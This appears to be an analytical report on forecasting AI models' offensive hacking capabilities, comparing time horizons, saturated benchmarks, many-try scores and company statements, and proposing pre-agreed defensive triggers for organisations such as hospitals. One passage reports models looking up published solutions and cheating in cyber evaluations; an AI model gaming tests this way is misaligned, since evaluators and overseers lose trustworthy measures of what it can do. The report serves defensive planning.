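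A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and was covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours, and with ten million tokens this rose to 10.5 hours. On that trend, using five times as many tokens increased the task length by as much as about ten months of progress would.

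In March 2026, before the announcement, AISI and Irregular reported that standard tests might now be underestimating what models could do. Extra tokens had rarely mattered until recently, because older models got lost in long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes. A careful reader could have inferred that the published time horizons were too low, but would have had to guess how much the next model would gain from a bigger token budget.

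### Tests that ran out of room

Ordinary test scores were easier to find than time horizons, and for most of 2025 they were a decent guide. Cybench, for example, is clearly relevant to hacking, and its dated results were public. Most models scored below 25% on it through late 2024, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. By November 2025 the best score was 82%.

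Then it reached saturation. The formula that Ho and colleagues use for test scores shows why saturation hides progress. The same improvement that lifts one model's score from 50% to 73% lifts another's from 95% to only 98%.

From November, the top Cybench score could rise by at most 18 points, however capable the next model was. Epoch AI found that saturation later hid the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same way.

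METR had early signs that its tasks were becoming too easy to give precise time horizons for the newest models. It enlarged its task set in January 2026, but already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR gives no precise estimates above that length. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are also getting harder to measure.

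Saturation is a kind of warning, because the next advance may not show up in the scores. Anthropic's red team treated it as one when it moved from CyberGym to Firefox. Once a test is saturated, a security manager could widen her range of dates instead of assuming that flat scores mean slow progress.

Scores can also be too high. Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their access. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model can look up the answer to an old puzzle but not a flaw nobody has found yet, so some of the rise in scores may have been a false alarm.

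### What a model can do in thirty tries

The rise in Sonnet 4.5's score with more tries and more money was another sort of clue in Anthropic's October 2025 results. On CyberGym, the model succeeded on 28.9% of tasks with one cheap try per task, and on 66.7% with thirty tries per task and no spending limit.

The model must have had almost no chance at about a third of the tasks and a fair chance at most of the others. With a 28.9% chance per try at every task, it would have solved practically all of them in thirty tries. The thirty-try score measures how many tasks a model can solve at all, and the one-try score measures how reliably it solves them.

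Within a few months, newer models seem to match in one try the scores that earlier models needed many tries to reach. Four months after Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym, almost exactly what Sonnet 4.5 had scored in thirty tries, though the two tests may have used different settings. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the puzzles in ten tries. Less than two months later, in November, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported that Opus 4.5 solved about 82% in one.

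Anthropic's post argued for repeated testing on the grounds that real attackers can make many attempts. It did not claim that a model's score with thirty tries predicts the next model's score with one try. The measure therefore fails the requirement that a leading indicator's link to later results be stated beforehand, and the examples were found by looking back for cases that fit.

The idea does make sense of the Firefox results, though. Opus 4.6 wrote two exploits in several hundred attempts, which looked like failure. As a many-try score, the same result meant that writing a browser exploit had just become possible for a model, and that a later model might do it routinely. Two successes weren't enough to predict whether the next model would write five exploits or 181.

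### Company statements, bug reports and coding scores

The company warning that came closest to giving a usable date was OpenAI's prediction, in November 2025, that its models would soon reach its High threshold for hacking. OpenAI made the prediction 140 days before the announcement and had defined the threshold in April, so the prediction was explicitly linked to the capability. The company treated a model as High within three months, but it was judging its own prediction.

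Maintainers had less to gain from exaggerating. Stenberg's post on the new AI tools that had found real faults in curl came out in October 2025, six months before the Mythos announcement. The same month, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) said that AI agents were getting better at every phase of an attack "faster than most of us expected". It cited XBOW's system, which had submitted more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. Six months later, Bruce Schneier, who runs the site, dismissed the Mythos announcement as hype, which suggests that a person can accept that AI is getting better at hacking and still reject claims about the size of a particular jump.

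Confirmed bug reports produce the fewest false alarms, because somebody has checked each one. They also approximate the number of patches a security manager has to plan for. In May 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVEs after scanning its own products with AI, compared with fewer than five in a typical month, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability*. That count measured the workload well but came a month too late to predict anything about Mythos Preview. Bug reports also don't show when exploits will appear.

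Coding scores rose early and pointed in the right direction, but they gave a false alarm for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was strong at coding but could not take over a browser. The combined capability score from Ho and colleagues tracked software horizons better than most single tests, explaining 85% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the median single test. Epoch AI built a version for hacking but did not publish it until June 2026.

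### Forecasting models from 2025

In 2025, several people published rates of progress that others could check against later data. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that time horizons on software tasks double about every four months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI later calculated. Peters's doubling time of five months for hacking is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus found with professional experts.

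The two studies agree much less on the time horizons than on how fast they grow. Extending Peters's trend from six minutes in June 2025 gives about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the newest models Lyptus tested came out. Lyptus measured about three hours for those models, ten times as long. The studies used different tasks, human timings and limits on the model's work. A bank could have taken the growth rate from either study, but its estimate of how long a task current models could do would have depended heavily on which one it read.

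ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found the same pattern in METR's software data. Changing how the analysis treats human timings moved the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the timings are wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, an error that large would shift the date when models reach a given task length by more than five months.

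The dates in *AI 2027* were harder to use. The *AI 2027* team has since judged that AI progress overall is running at about 70 to 90% of the story's pace, yet a model like Agent-2, the story's hacking model, arrived nine or ten months earlier than in the story. Someone who had correctly slowed the whole timeline would have made the forecast for that model worse.

### An audit of the evidence

Forecasters rely on a small number of measurements. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and decided he had to check the public record first. He collected published results for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

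Many forecasts of AI ability are based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 models that anyone can download had a METR time horizon. Of the 71 quantitative results in his collection, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme.

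He also found that changing the test can change the trend. For seven systems METR measured on both versions of its task set, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. At that ratio, a seven-month doubling time on the old version would become 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true ratio could be close to 1.

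Costa suggests five questions to ask of any indicator. Is it clear what the measure is supposed to capture? Has anyone measured both the predictor and the outcome for enough systems? Has anyone linked different versions of a test properly? Does the record include the testing conditions, such as the token limit? And does the stated uncertainty allow for how few sources there are?

AISI's hacking trend does well on most of these. AISI describes the skills and the token limit, and it needs no compute estimates because it relates horizons to release dates. The trend's weak point is the number of sources. AISI's 4.7 months and METR's 4.2 come from different tasks but the same method and many of the same models, so they support each other less than two unrelated measurements would.

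Costa describes his collection as an audit sample, not a census, so the percentages might change with a different selection. He still thinks forecasts are possible, as long as forecasters treat a predicted date as a claim about a particular way of measuring.

### Ranking the indicators

The table ranks the public indicators by how well they predicted the direction of progress, its timing and the size of the jump. A rank of 1 is best, and a dash means the indicator gave no usable forecast.

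| Indicator | Warning from | Direction | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking time horizons | July 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Success over many attempts | October 2025 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Maintainers' confirmed reports | October 2025 | 1 | – | – |
| Company threshold statements | November 2025 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Hacking test scores | During 2025 | 4 | – | – |
| Coding scores | During 2025 | 6 | – | – |

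All six measures pointed the right way, so the first ranking mostly reflects how hard each would have been to fake or misread. Time horizons rank first on timing, even though they were about eight months late at Peters's rate, because hardly any other measure produced a date. They also rank first on size because hardly any other measure produced an amount. A forecast of 40 minutes is bad when the actual figure is two hours, but a manager who had it could at least see how wrong she had been and adjust.

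Combining these indicators would have worked better than relying on any one of them. In December 2025, a manager could have taken the direction of change from curl's maintainers and a rough date from Peters, then moved that date earlier because OpenAI expected to reach its own threshold soon. She might have settled on mid-2026.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

An indicator is a poor trigger for a fixed action when its value depends heavily on how the test was run. Suppose a hospital decides to take its booking system offline for emergency patching once a model's 80% hacking horizon passes one hour. One of the models that AISI tested had a horizon of 40 minutes under the low token limit and four hours under the high one, so whether the hospital shut the system down would depend on which result it happened to read.

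Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend setting triggers for reassessment. For example, if an AI system completes multi-week software projects by itself, planners should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress. They also recommend tracking indicators more than once a year, and tracking many at once, because "triangulation across multiple imperfect signals matters more than any single, definitive metric".

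Reassessment takes time, and a nervous board can spend months on it. Suppose a hospital needs six weeks to approve an emergency budget and eight weeks to do the work. OpenAI's November prediction would have left enough time for both, but a warning ten weeks ahead would be enough only if the board had already approved the budget. Sarma and colleagues compare this kind of advance approval to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on how likely it is.

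A board can match each response to the quality of the warning. An action is worth taking when the chance of the danger exceeds the action's cost divided by the amount it would save. Rehearsing an emergency patch might cost $20,000 and save $200,000 if a dangerous model arrives, so it is worth doing if the chance of that is above 10%. The $1 million programme that saves $2 million needs a chance above 50%. The board could agree to rehearse when maintainers start confirming AI's findings, and to release the larger sum when an independent tester confirms that a model can write browser exploits. The security manager then only has to show that the agreed event has happened, without having to win an argument about AI in front of people who may not follow it.

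This also lets her act on the announcement itself. Many criminals will first get a new ability from models that anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. At that lag, criminals would have something like Mythos Preview between August and November. The interval could be shorter, because attackers also use closed models through ordinary accounts, as the hacker in Mexico did. But a hospital with an approved plan could have begun patching on 8 April, probably several months before most of these criminals had a comparable model.
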